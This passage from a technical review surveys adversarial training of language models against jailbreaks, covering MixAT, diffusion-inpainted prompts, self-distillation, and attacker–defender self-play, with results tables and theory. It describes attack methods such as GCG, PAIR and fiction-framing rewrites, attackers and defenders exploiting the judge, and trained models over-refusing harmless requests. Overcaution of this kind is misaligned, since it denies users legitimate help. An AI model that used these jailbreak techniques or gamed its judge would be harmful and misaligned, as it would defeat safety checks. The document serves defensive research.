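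With 40 requests, MixAT and the alternating version differ by only three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama. Varying the share of paraphrases on Zephyr gives a better comparison. MixAT had the lower any-attack rate at eight of the nine shares tried, often by a wide margin, so combining the attacks seems to help. The exact share matters less. Using paraphrases in a tenth of the batches cut the any-attack rate from 75% to 22.5%, and at shares of 30% and above, the rate varied between 5% and 20% with no clear trend.

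Repeating the training or the attacks gave very different results on some measures. When Dékány's group trained Zephyr three times with different random seeds, compliance with XSTest was 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. Differences of ten or twenty points in over-refusal between two single runs therefore mean little. Repeated attacks on one embedding-trained Zephyr gave any-attack rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while the MixAT model's rates stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%.

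The standard models were also trained and tested with weights compressed to four bits. Without compression, the any-attack rate on Zephyr rose from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for embedding attacks alone. Experimenters should test a model in the form people will use.

Training Llama-3-8B with MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes on one H200 processor, at an estimated cost of $8. Adding the GCG prompts raised that to almost 13 hours and $64. MixAT cost less overall than training on embedding attacks alone, but only because it made 300 weight updates instead of 760. Each update took about 70% longer. MixAT also lowered Llama's conversation score on MT-Bench from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, while training on embedding attacks alone lowered it to 65.7.

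### Generating prompts to fit an answer

Distributional Adversarial Training, which Hu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, starts with a harmful answer and generates prompts that could have led to it, rather than paraphrasing a request that someone wrote.

An ordinary language model gives the probability of an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it represents prompt and answer together as a joint probability $p(x,y)$. By fixing the answer and leaving the prompt blank, an experimenter can sample prompts from

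$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{\sum_{x'}p(x',y)}$$

This is called inpainting, after the practice of filling in missing parts of a picture. It needs no gradients or access to the model under attack.

The training data came from 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, each paired with the beginning of a compliant answer. For each behaviour, the diffusion model LLaDA generated 1,000 candidate prompts. The researchers gave every candidate to the model they wanted to train, scored its replies with a judge, and kept the 16 prompts per behaviour that produced the most harmful replies, for a total of 1,600.

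Training then ran an embedding attack on each prompt. For Llama-3-8B the attack had 20 steps and effectively no limit on the size of the change. The objective was

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of harmful answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual loss that trains the model towards a refusal and away from the harmful answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the retain-set penalty. Averaging over generated prompts widens the training set, and maximizing over $\delta$ finds the worst change near each prompt. Hu's group also proves that the error from using generated prompts shrinks as the diffusion model more closely matches real language.

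That closeness is hardest to achieve for the most closely guarded subjects, where it matters most. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, points out that developers usually filter harmful material out of a model's training text. A diffusion model that has seen little about some harm may generate unreliable prompts for it, so training on its prompts could cover those subjects least well.

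Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a different collection from the one used in training. The attacks included 1,000 repetitions of each plain request and 1,024 inpainted prompts per request:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request repeated | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
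| Altered embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Altered activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The any-attack rate of 36% is less than half of MixAT's. On Qwen2.5-14B the difference was larger, at 18% against 75%.

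Both parts of the method contributed. The model trained on generated prompts without the embedding attack resisted inpainting slightly better than the full version, but Best-of-N succeeded against it on 88% of requests. Adding the embedding attack reduced that to zero.

Training made the model much less helpful. Its compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, so it refused more than half of them. Training with embedding attacks on the original requests lowered compliance by exactly the same amount, so the wider training set gave more protection without more over-refusal. The circuit-breaker model's higher figure is not comparable, because XSTest was part of its training data. XSTest figures are also not comparable between papers, since Llama-3-8B without adversarial training scores 98.0% in *MixAT* and 66.0% here.

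### How much the test favours the method

Inpainting supplied the training prompts and was also one of the attacks used to test the models. For the models trained on altered embeddings, on altered activations and with MixAT, the any-attack rate equals the inpainting rate, so inpainting succeeded on every request where any other attack did.

The table can be used to estimate roughly the any-attack rate without inpainting. That rate must be at least the highest success rate among the other four attacks and at most the sum of their rates. This gives 4% to 10% for MixAT, 8% to 18% for distributional training, and 13% to 17% for training on embedding attacks alone. Distributional training shows no lead over MixAT on those four attacks and might be worse.

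The test requests were new, and inpainted prompts built against Llama-3-8B transferred to five other models more often than prompts from GCG or Best-of-N. If such prompts resemble what people might type, resisting them matters more than resisting GCG. But prompts from one diffusion model could share a style that a defended model learns to recognise. Redwood Research suspected that its classifier had done this with examples made using its contractors' tool.

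The paper's introduction discusses past-tense and translated requests, but its experiments test neither. Adding a past-tense test would take little work, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. Testing prompts from a second, unrelated generator would also help show whether the model resists natural wording in general or only LLaDA's wording.

Two further experiments tested which generated prompts matter. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The rate was 32% for the main model, which was also trained on 16 per behaviour. The models in this experiment complied with roughly 40% of XSTest prompts, compared with 46.4% for the main model, so their greater caution may explain some of the difference.

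In the second experiment, Hu's group trained one model on the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. Inpainting attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the first model and 61% against the second. Training on a single effective prompt protected the model better than training on 16 ineffective ones, so more data is not enough by itself.

The researchers conclude that training prompts need to be data-specific, but their experiment doesn't establish that. They ranked prompts by their effect on the model they were about to train, and a prompt that exploits a peculiarity of that model would also rank highly. Ranking the same prompts by how many other models they work on would test the conclusion directly.

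When Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the released models again, PAIR succeeded on 38% of requests against the Llama model, up from 8%, and on 35% against the Qwen model, up from 0%. The any-attack rates rose to 47% and 44%. Their version of PAIR was also stronger against untrained models, so the original test had probably been too easy. Inpainting succeeded on only 15% of requests against Llama this time, leaving PAIR as the main weakness. Distributional training still did better than latent training and circuit breakers, which had any-attack rates of 96% and 98%. It also did better against PAIR alone, which succeeded on 56% and 48% of requests against the other two, so some of the benefit of distributional training extends beyond inpainting.

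### Learning to turn back

All these methods widen the set of prompts. A model can also fail after it has begun to comply, and its training may not have included examples of how to recover from there. Qi and others addressed this in 2025 by training models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Adversarial Self-Distillation (Akhondzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) uses harmful beginnings that the model itself produces under attack.

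The chance of turning back can be written as

$$r_\theta(\tilde{x},w)=\Pr\big[\text{the finished reply refuses}\;\big|\;\tilde{x},\,w\big]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacking prompt and $w$ is the part of the reply already written. A model can refuse almost always from an empty reply and almost never from a compliant opening. Training towards one fixed refusal and away from one fixed harmful answer checks the model's probabilities only along those two texts. Akhondzadeh's group proves that two models can have the same training loss although one always recovers from some other opening and the other never does. The proof lets the probabilities after different openings vary independently. In a real network they share weights, so recovery may improve anyway, but the loss does not guarantee it.

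Each round begins with a new search that combines GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, inpainting and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. The model then answers the successful prompts, and training uses only the answers that a judge marks as harmful. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the unaltered request followed by the same partial answer, and computes its own probabilities for each next token. Because the teacher's input doesn't contain the attack, these probabilities often favour words that lead back to a refusal.

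The update moves the model in training, the student, towards the teacher by reducing the divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token $v$. Suppose there are only two options, to continue complying or to break off. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. It falls to zero when they agree. Each term is weighted by the student's probability, so the loss concentrates on continuations that the student finds likely and the teacher does not. The same loss on harmless prompts, where both copies read the same text, serves as the retain set.

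If $K$ is the expected sum of these divergences over the rest of a reply, the student's chance of recovering differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This guarantee is weak for long replies. An average divergence of only 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K=2$ and a bound of 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The guarantee is also useful only if the teacher recovers, so for Llama the researchers gave the teacher an added instruction, which stated that the request was harmful and had to be refused.

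These are their results on the 100 JailbreakBench requests:

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request repeated | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Distributional | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
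| Distributional, then self-distillation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Distributional | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

The 8% for Llama is probably too low. The group ran ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest any-attack rate on the test requests. The rate was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth, mostly because repeating the plain request began to work more often. Choosing the round using a separate set of requests would have avoided this bias.

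Llama was trained on every kind of attack in the test, and Qwen on all of them except the repeated plain request. Both were trained on PAIR prompts, but distributional training used none. Much of the improvement over distributional training comes from PAIR, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning to recover from the effect of training on more varied attacks. Training without PAIR and then testing on it would show how far the protection extends to an attack left out of training.

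The evidence for recovery itself is mixed. On Qwen, the self-distilled model still often refused after a forced compliant opening, while Hu's model mostly broke down. On Llama, both models complied 9% of the time after eight forced tokens, and Hu's refused explicitly more often, at 16% against 6%. The self-distilled Llama's strong resistance to attacks may therefore have little to do with recovery.

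Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's refusals also blocked the attacks. After three rounds on Llama, it cut the any-attack rate to 2%, but compliance on XSTest fell to 3.6%. Self-distillation resisted attacks about as well and kept far more of the model's helpfulness. But its final Llama run also used a lower learning rate and a better retain set. Half of the 1,000 prompts in that set were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the retain set for ordinary fine-tuning contained only everyday conversations.

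The self-distilled Qwen also had only everyday conversations in its retain set, and it became very sensitive to individual words. After training, it refused 68% of harmless XSTest requests that use a word such as "kill" in another sense, up from 8%, and 92% of harmless requests for definitions, up from 0%. Repeating Qwen's training with the Llama retain set and no other changes would show how much of this over-refusal the lookalike requests can prevent.

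## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

A new search in every round gives the defender fresh prompts, but the search program stays the same. PAIR uses the same instructions in the tenth round as in the first, so a defender can learn to recognise the kind of prompt it writes. If the attacker is also a model in training, as in MART, its methods can change. More recent experiments use reinforcement learning. A model produces several outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and the weight update makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. As the defender improves, the attacker stops receiving high rewards for tricks that no longer work.

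### One round and its rewards

A round starts from a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of requests for a program that deletes government files and for one that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites the seed, either to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewrite and answers it. A judge model then decides whether the rewrite is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

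In Liu's method, Self-RedTeam, the defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the opposite of the defender's total, plus a bonus if the rewrite kept the seed's harmful or harmless character and a penalty if it did not. The table sets every reward to 1 for illustration and leaves out the points for correct formatting:

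| Seed | Rewrite | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Refuses | 2 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 | 3 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Gives safe information | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Helps | 2 | −3 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Helps | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 1 |

The harmless seeds discourage the defender from refusing everything. If half the seeds are harmless and the attacker keeps harmless seeds harmless and harmful seeds harmful, a defender that refuses everything gets an average reward of 1, while one that always responds correctly gets 2. If all the seeds were harmful, refusing everything would get the maximum reward.

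### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for the attacker and the defender and gives each role different instructions. Each role writes out reasoning that its opponent never sees. The 26,000 seed prompts come from WildJailbreak; the attacker rewrites half of them, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. Because the roles have opposing rewards, the update normalises each role's rewards separately. The game is based on a theorem that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, though training may never reach an equilibrium.

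Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They added a retain set of 30,000 harmless prompts with the original model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 36.9% before training, 21.0% after training without the retain set, and 38.1% after training with it. However, adding the retain set raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%, compared with 74.2% before training.

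Attacks not used in training also succeeded less often against the 14-billion-weight model. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66% of requests, down from 76%. That test had only 50 requests, so the drop is a difference of five requests.

Two other groups later attacked the released 7-billion-weight model, and both found that GCG's success rate fell more than PAIR's. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report that GCG's rate fell from 61.6% to 23.4% and PAIR's from 45.0% to 37.2%. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) report that GCG's fell from 43.9% to 22.5% and PAIR's from 44.4% to 31.9%. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but both found that readable attacks such as PAIR's remained a problem.

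When the attacker and defender share weights, the original model's safety training can carry over into the attacker role. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

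### AdvGame: two models and a judge that compares

Paulus's group therefore trained separate attacker and defender models in a method called AdvGame. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender writes two answers to each version. The judge picks the better of two texts instead of scoring each one separately. Both models train on these choices with DPO, the preference loss that Meta-SecAlign also uses. For harmful seeds, the judge favours answers that engage with the user and offer safe, related information over blunt refusals.

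AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This reward is not the exact opposite of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. An attacker's rewrite that changes the meaning of the seed prompt always loses to one that keeps it. Both models generate their training texts using a moving average of their recent weights, which makes training steadier.

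On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time, about as often as against Self-RedTeam. The researchers aimed at readable attacks and left unreadable ones, such as GCG's, to filters. The model's MMLU score did not change, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3.

Llama-3.1-8B became similarly resistant to PAIR (9.1%, down from 42.5%), but its compliance with harmless requests written like jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write convincing examples of these requests, so the defender got little practice answering them.

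AdvGame may outperform Self-RedTeam partly because it used more computing time. Its runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours. A Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four processors of the same type, or at most 16 processor-hours.

### AdvGRPO: training the attacker first

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage relative to the group:

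$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four attacks earn 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. The successful one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the update favours the successful attack. If all four earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from them, which is why a weak attacker is a problem. When Bullwinkel's group started both models untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing better ones.

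Their method, AdvGRPO, therefore trains the attacker alone first, against a frozen GPT-4.1. This raised the success rate of single prompts by a Qwen2.5-14B attacker from 33.0% to 79.5% on HarmBench requests. Removing a model's refusals is evidently not enough to make it a good attacker, since models that other researchers had modified in this way did much worse. One version of Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of 14.0%.

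Joint training then alternates between ten updates of one model and ten of the other. GPT-4.1 scores the defender's answer from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the harmful request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is $a(c+d)/200$, so it is zero if the answer ignores the request. The defender receives 1 minus this reward. On harmless requests, which make up half of its training, the defender is instead scored for relevance and detail, so a refusal scores zero. The attacker also receives a reward for prompts that are coherent and stay on the original request. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of reward before adding them, because rewards that vary little would otherwise have almost no influence.

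All three methods have results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the figure before and after training, as measured in the method's own paper. The first four rows are attack success rates on fixed prompts, and the last two are compliance with harmless requests:

| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
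| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN (role-play jailbreaks) | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| Harmless jailbreak lookalikes | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| XSTest | 94.8% → 96.0% | 82.4% → 81.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

The starting figures differ even though the model is the same, mainly because the groups used different judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the figures for the other two methods from Paulus's paper and concluded that AdvGRPO preserves XSTest compliance better. But AdvGame started from a lower figure on that test and lost only 1.2 points.

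AdvGRPO's defender was less resistant when trained with a 7-billion-weight attacker than with the stronger one (31.7% on WildJailbreak), but it answered more of the harmless lookalikes (95.6%). Each result comes from one run, and no new PAIR or GCG search was run against the defender, so its resistance to an attacker that adapts to it is unknown.

### Variety of attacks

An attacker that faces a fixed defender, as Redwood Research's contractors did, has little reason to stop using a trick that works. To measure the effect, Liu's group had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks each from an attacker trained alone and one trained through self-play into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained alone used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of its attacks.

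If $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$, the entropy $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$ measures how evenly the attacks are spread across tactics, and $2^H$ gives an effective number of tactics. This number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone, though three tactics still made up 82% of the self-play attacks. A measure of how much the attacks differ in meaning was only 4% higher for the self-play attacker than for the untrained one, so self-play seems to have mostly preserved variety rather than added to it.

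Joint training can still produce attacks with little variety. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that self-play against a single defender often narrowed to one class of attack, and that training against many defenders with different strengths countered this. *DACE* (2026) instead adds a reward for using different strategies.

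Rewarding varied wording is less effective. In Bullwinkel's experiments, the attacker began presenting nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable word choice produced some new settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the attacker still hid each request inside a fictional or professional scenario. The bonus also lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. These attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so the results don't show how much variety joint training would preserve.

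The link between varied attacks and a robust defender is also uncertain. On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam without private reasoning produced less varied attacks in Liu's diversity tests than the main version did, but it let through fewer WildJailbreak attacks (30.8% compared with 37.2%). Removing the reasoning also changed how the defender answered, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attack variety. An experimenter could do so by training defenders on equally effective sets of attacks that differ only in the number of tactics.

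### Ways the game goes wrong

Attackers can earn rewards by changing the meaning of the seed prompt they rewrite. When Liu's attacker was trained alone, the share of its rewrites that stayed harmful or harmless like the seed fell to about 60%. A check for harmfulness alone would miss a request for malware that became a request for a fraud plan, because both are harmful. AdvGame's judge compares the rewrite's meaning with the seed's. Bullwinkel's attackers sometimes answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the defender, so the researchers gave no prompt reward to texts with features such as code blocks and numbered lists.

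Both models can also exploit the judge. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers separately instead of comparing them, rewards went up but the defender got worse, with attack success rising from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards. Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence of progress unless scores from a different judge also improve. Liu's group trained a model with one judge and scored it with another, and most of the safety gains remained. Bullwinkel's group gave the defender no reward for answering English requests mainly in a non-Latin script, which could otherwise confuse the judge.

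Harmless seeds don't always prevent over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B trained by self-play without private reasoning complied with only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. When Paulus's group replaced DPO with GRPO, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against Llama 1.5% of the time, but it complied with only 45.6% of the harmless prompts. Compliance did not collapse this way when Bullwinkel's group trained Qwen with GRPO, so the rewards or the model may be as much the cause as the algorithm.

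Finally, a defender may forget how to resist attacks that the attacker no longer uses. *DACE* mixes past attacks into training to prevent this. Testing each saved defender against every earlier attacker would reveal this forgetting, which may not show up in the latest attacker's success rate.

### Whether the attacker needs to keep learning

A fair test of joint training needs a version in which the attacker writes prompts but stops learning. Paulus and colleagues trained such a version of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, with an attacker that had learned only the required output format. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against its defender 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker was trained too. On HarmBench the difference was negligible (5.1% against 4.7%). Removing the moving average raised the two rates far more, to 49.5% and 19.9%. Much of AdvGame's success therefore comes from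 parts of the method that could be used with a fixed attacker.

Wen and colleagues got a different result with an attacker that they had first trained on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. These are their figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless lookalikes answered | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
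| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Here the learning attacker produced a more helpful but less safe defender. The defender trained on plain requests blocked as many attacks as the one trained with the frozen attacker, but it refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Training on rewritten prompts, both harmful and harmless, appears to have taught the defender not to rely on jailbreak style when deciding what to refuse. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and the safety scores, so the differences need checking with a second judge.

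Liu's comparison is harder to interpret because its baseline had no attacker at all and trained on the unmodified seeds. With the retain set included in both versions, self-play lowered WildJailbreak attack success on Qwen2.5-14B from 50.5% to 37.2%. On the 7-billion-weight model, it helped less on WildJailbreak (56.6% to 48.9%) and made almost no difference on HarmBench attacks or DAN. Self-play also used 50% more training samples, so any benefit could come from rewriting the seeds, the extra training or the attacker's ability to adapt.

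Bullwinkel's group ran joint training three times with the attacker's preparation and three times without it. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with preparation and 32.1% without, but the standard deviation without preparation was 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. The group did not test a frozen attacker.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the attacker's adaptation from the effect of the data it generates. An experimenter could save every attack from a joint training run and use them, in random order, to train a second defender from the same starting weights for the same number of updates. If the second defender resisted new PAIR and GCG searches as well as the first, the benefit would come from the collected attacks, which other developers could reuse without training an attacker. A third defender, trained against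 a well-prepared frozen attacker with the same total compute, would show whether continuing to train the attacker is worth the compute it uses.

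## Theoretical results on when robustness carries over

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has tried. But the existing proofs apply to very simple models or depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

### Short suffixes and long ones

Building a long GCG suffix takes more compute than building a short one, so it would help if training on short suffixes also protected a model against long ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for a very small transformer in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*.

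The network has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, a task called in-context learning. Each of the $N$ examples has an input $x_i$, a list of $d$ random numbers, and a label $y_i = w\cdot x_i$. The hidden rule $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict the label of one more input. The attacker adds $M$ examples and shifts each of their inputs by a distance of at most $\epsilon$ without correcting the labels. These misleading examples stand in for a suffix. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer.

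The network has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Fu and colleagues also replaced the training loss with an upper bound that they could minimise exactly, and they assumed unlimited training from a suitable starting point. If $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$ and the suffixes are not much longer than the rest of the prompt, the average error under the worst attack is at most

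$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. Lengthening the test suffix from 100 to 400 examples multiplies $M_{\text{test}}^2$ by 16. Lengthening the training suffix from 10 to 20 multiplies $M_{\text{train}}^4$ by 16 as well, so the last term stays the same. The training length therefore needs to grow only as the square root of the test length.

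The theorem behind this formula includes the constants. When the numbers in each input are independent and have variance 1, it becomes

$$\text{error}\le 2d\left(1+\frac{s(M_{\text{test}})}{s(M_{\text{train}})^2}\right),\qquad s(M)=1+\frac{d+1}{N+M}+\frac{\epsilon^2 d\,M^2}{(N+M)^2}$$

On prompts without an attack, the trained network's average prediction is the right answer divided by $s(M_{\text{train}})$. These are the results for $N=100$, $d=10$, $\epsilon^2=10$ and a test suffix of 100 examples:

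| Training suffix | Average prediction, as a share of the right answer | Upper bound on error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 160 |
| 20 | 26% | 55 |
| 100 | 4% | 21 |

Adversarial training makes this network more robust by shrinking its predictions towards zero. The theorem's upper bound cannot fall below $2d$, which is 20 here, while a network that always outputs zero, whatever the prompt, has an average error of 5. The theorem therefore shows how a loose bound changes with suffix length, but does not establish that training on short suffixes produces a model that is both robust and useful.

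The result holds only because each change is limited. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) that without that limit, an attacker can make an ordinarily trained network of this kind give any answer by replacing a single example. The network averages the contributions of its examples, so one large enough contribution can outweigh the rest. With 40 examples, raising one contribution by 4,000 moves the average by 100.

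Anwar and colleagues also trained larger networks, with the GPT-2 architecture, on attacks that altered three of 40 examples. These networks became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven, so protection against longer attacks is not limited to the simplest network. However, attacks calculated from the simple network's formula caused errors in the larger networks without producing the answers the attacker intended. The two kinds of network evidently process examples differently, so a theorem about one may not apply to the other.

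Fu's network also lacks positional encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each token. This matters because Howe and colleagues found that moving a GCG string within the prompt undid much of the protection against it. He and Xing (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, studied a similar regression task and derived an upper bound on the gap between error on training prompts and error on new ones. Trainable positional encoding adds a term to this bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training prompts, and longer prompts do not shrink it. The encoding widens the gap further under attack, and simulations showed the same effect. But positional encoding has no benefit to offset the wider gap in this task, because the order of the examples, unlike word order in language, carries no meaning.

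### Suffix length in language models

Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success by at least 30% in every test. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, versus 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

GCG's success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The pattern was less consistent for attacks not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, another suffix attack. Two other suffix attacks almost never worked after training, so there was little variation to explain.

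Even the high correlations are weak evidence for the square root. Under almost any theory, attack success should rise with the test length and fall with the training length, so $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, without the square root, could also correlate with attack success.

Training on longer suffixes gave no extra protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and was 55% after training on 50-token ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 71% to 20% with 5-token suffixes and was 26% with 50-token ones. These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only suffixes, but they limit what an experimenter can gain by choosing the right suffix length.

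### From embeddings to typed tokens

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used the same regression task to ask why training on altered embeddings protects against typed attacks. They added a matrix $W$ that turns each input into an embedding. During training the attacker shifts the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$, while in the test it shifts $M$ of the original inputs by up to $\rho$. The error is then at most

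$$O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W$ stretches different directions. The proof again uses a substitute for the training loss, and it requires that an embedding contain no more numbers than an input.

Suppose $W$ has two singular values, both equal to 1. The second fraction is 2 without adversarial training, 1 when $\epsilon=1$, and 0.12 when $\epsilon=2$. Training against larger changes to the embeddings therefore gives a better guarantee against changes to the inputs. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5 instead, the fraction at $\epsilon=1$ is 15, so unequal singular values weaken the guarantee.

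This may explain the success of embedding attacks, but the explanation has gaps even within the simple model. The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows only if $W$ stays the same, but training also changes $W$. A very large $\epsilon$ also pushes the network's predictions towards zero, which also happened with long training suffixes. In their experiments with language models, Fu and Wang kept $\epsilon$ at 0.05. If the smallest singular value were 1, an $\epsilon$ of that size would change the denominator by less than 0.001%.

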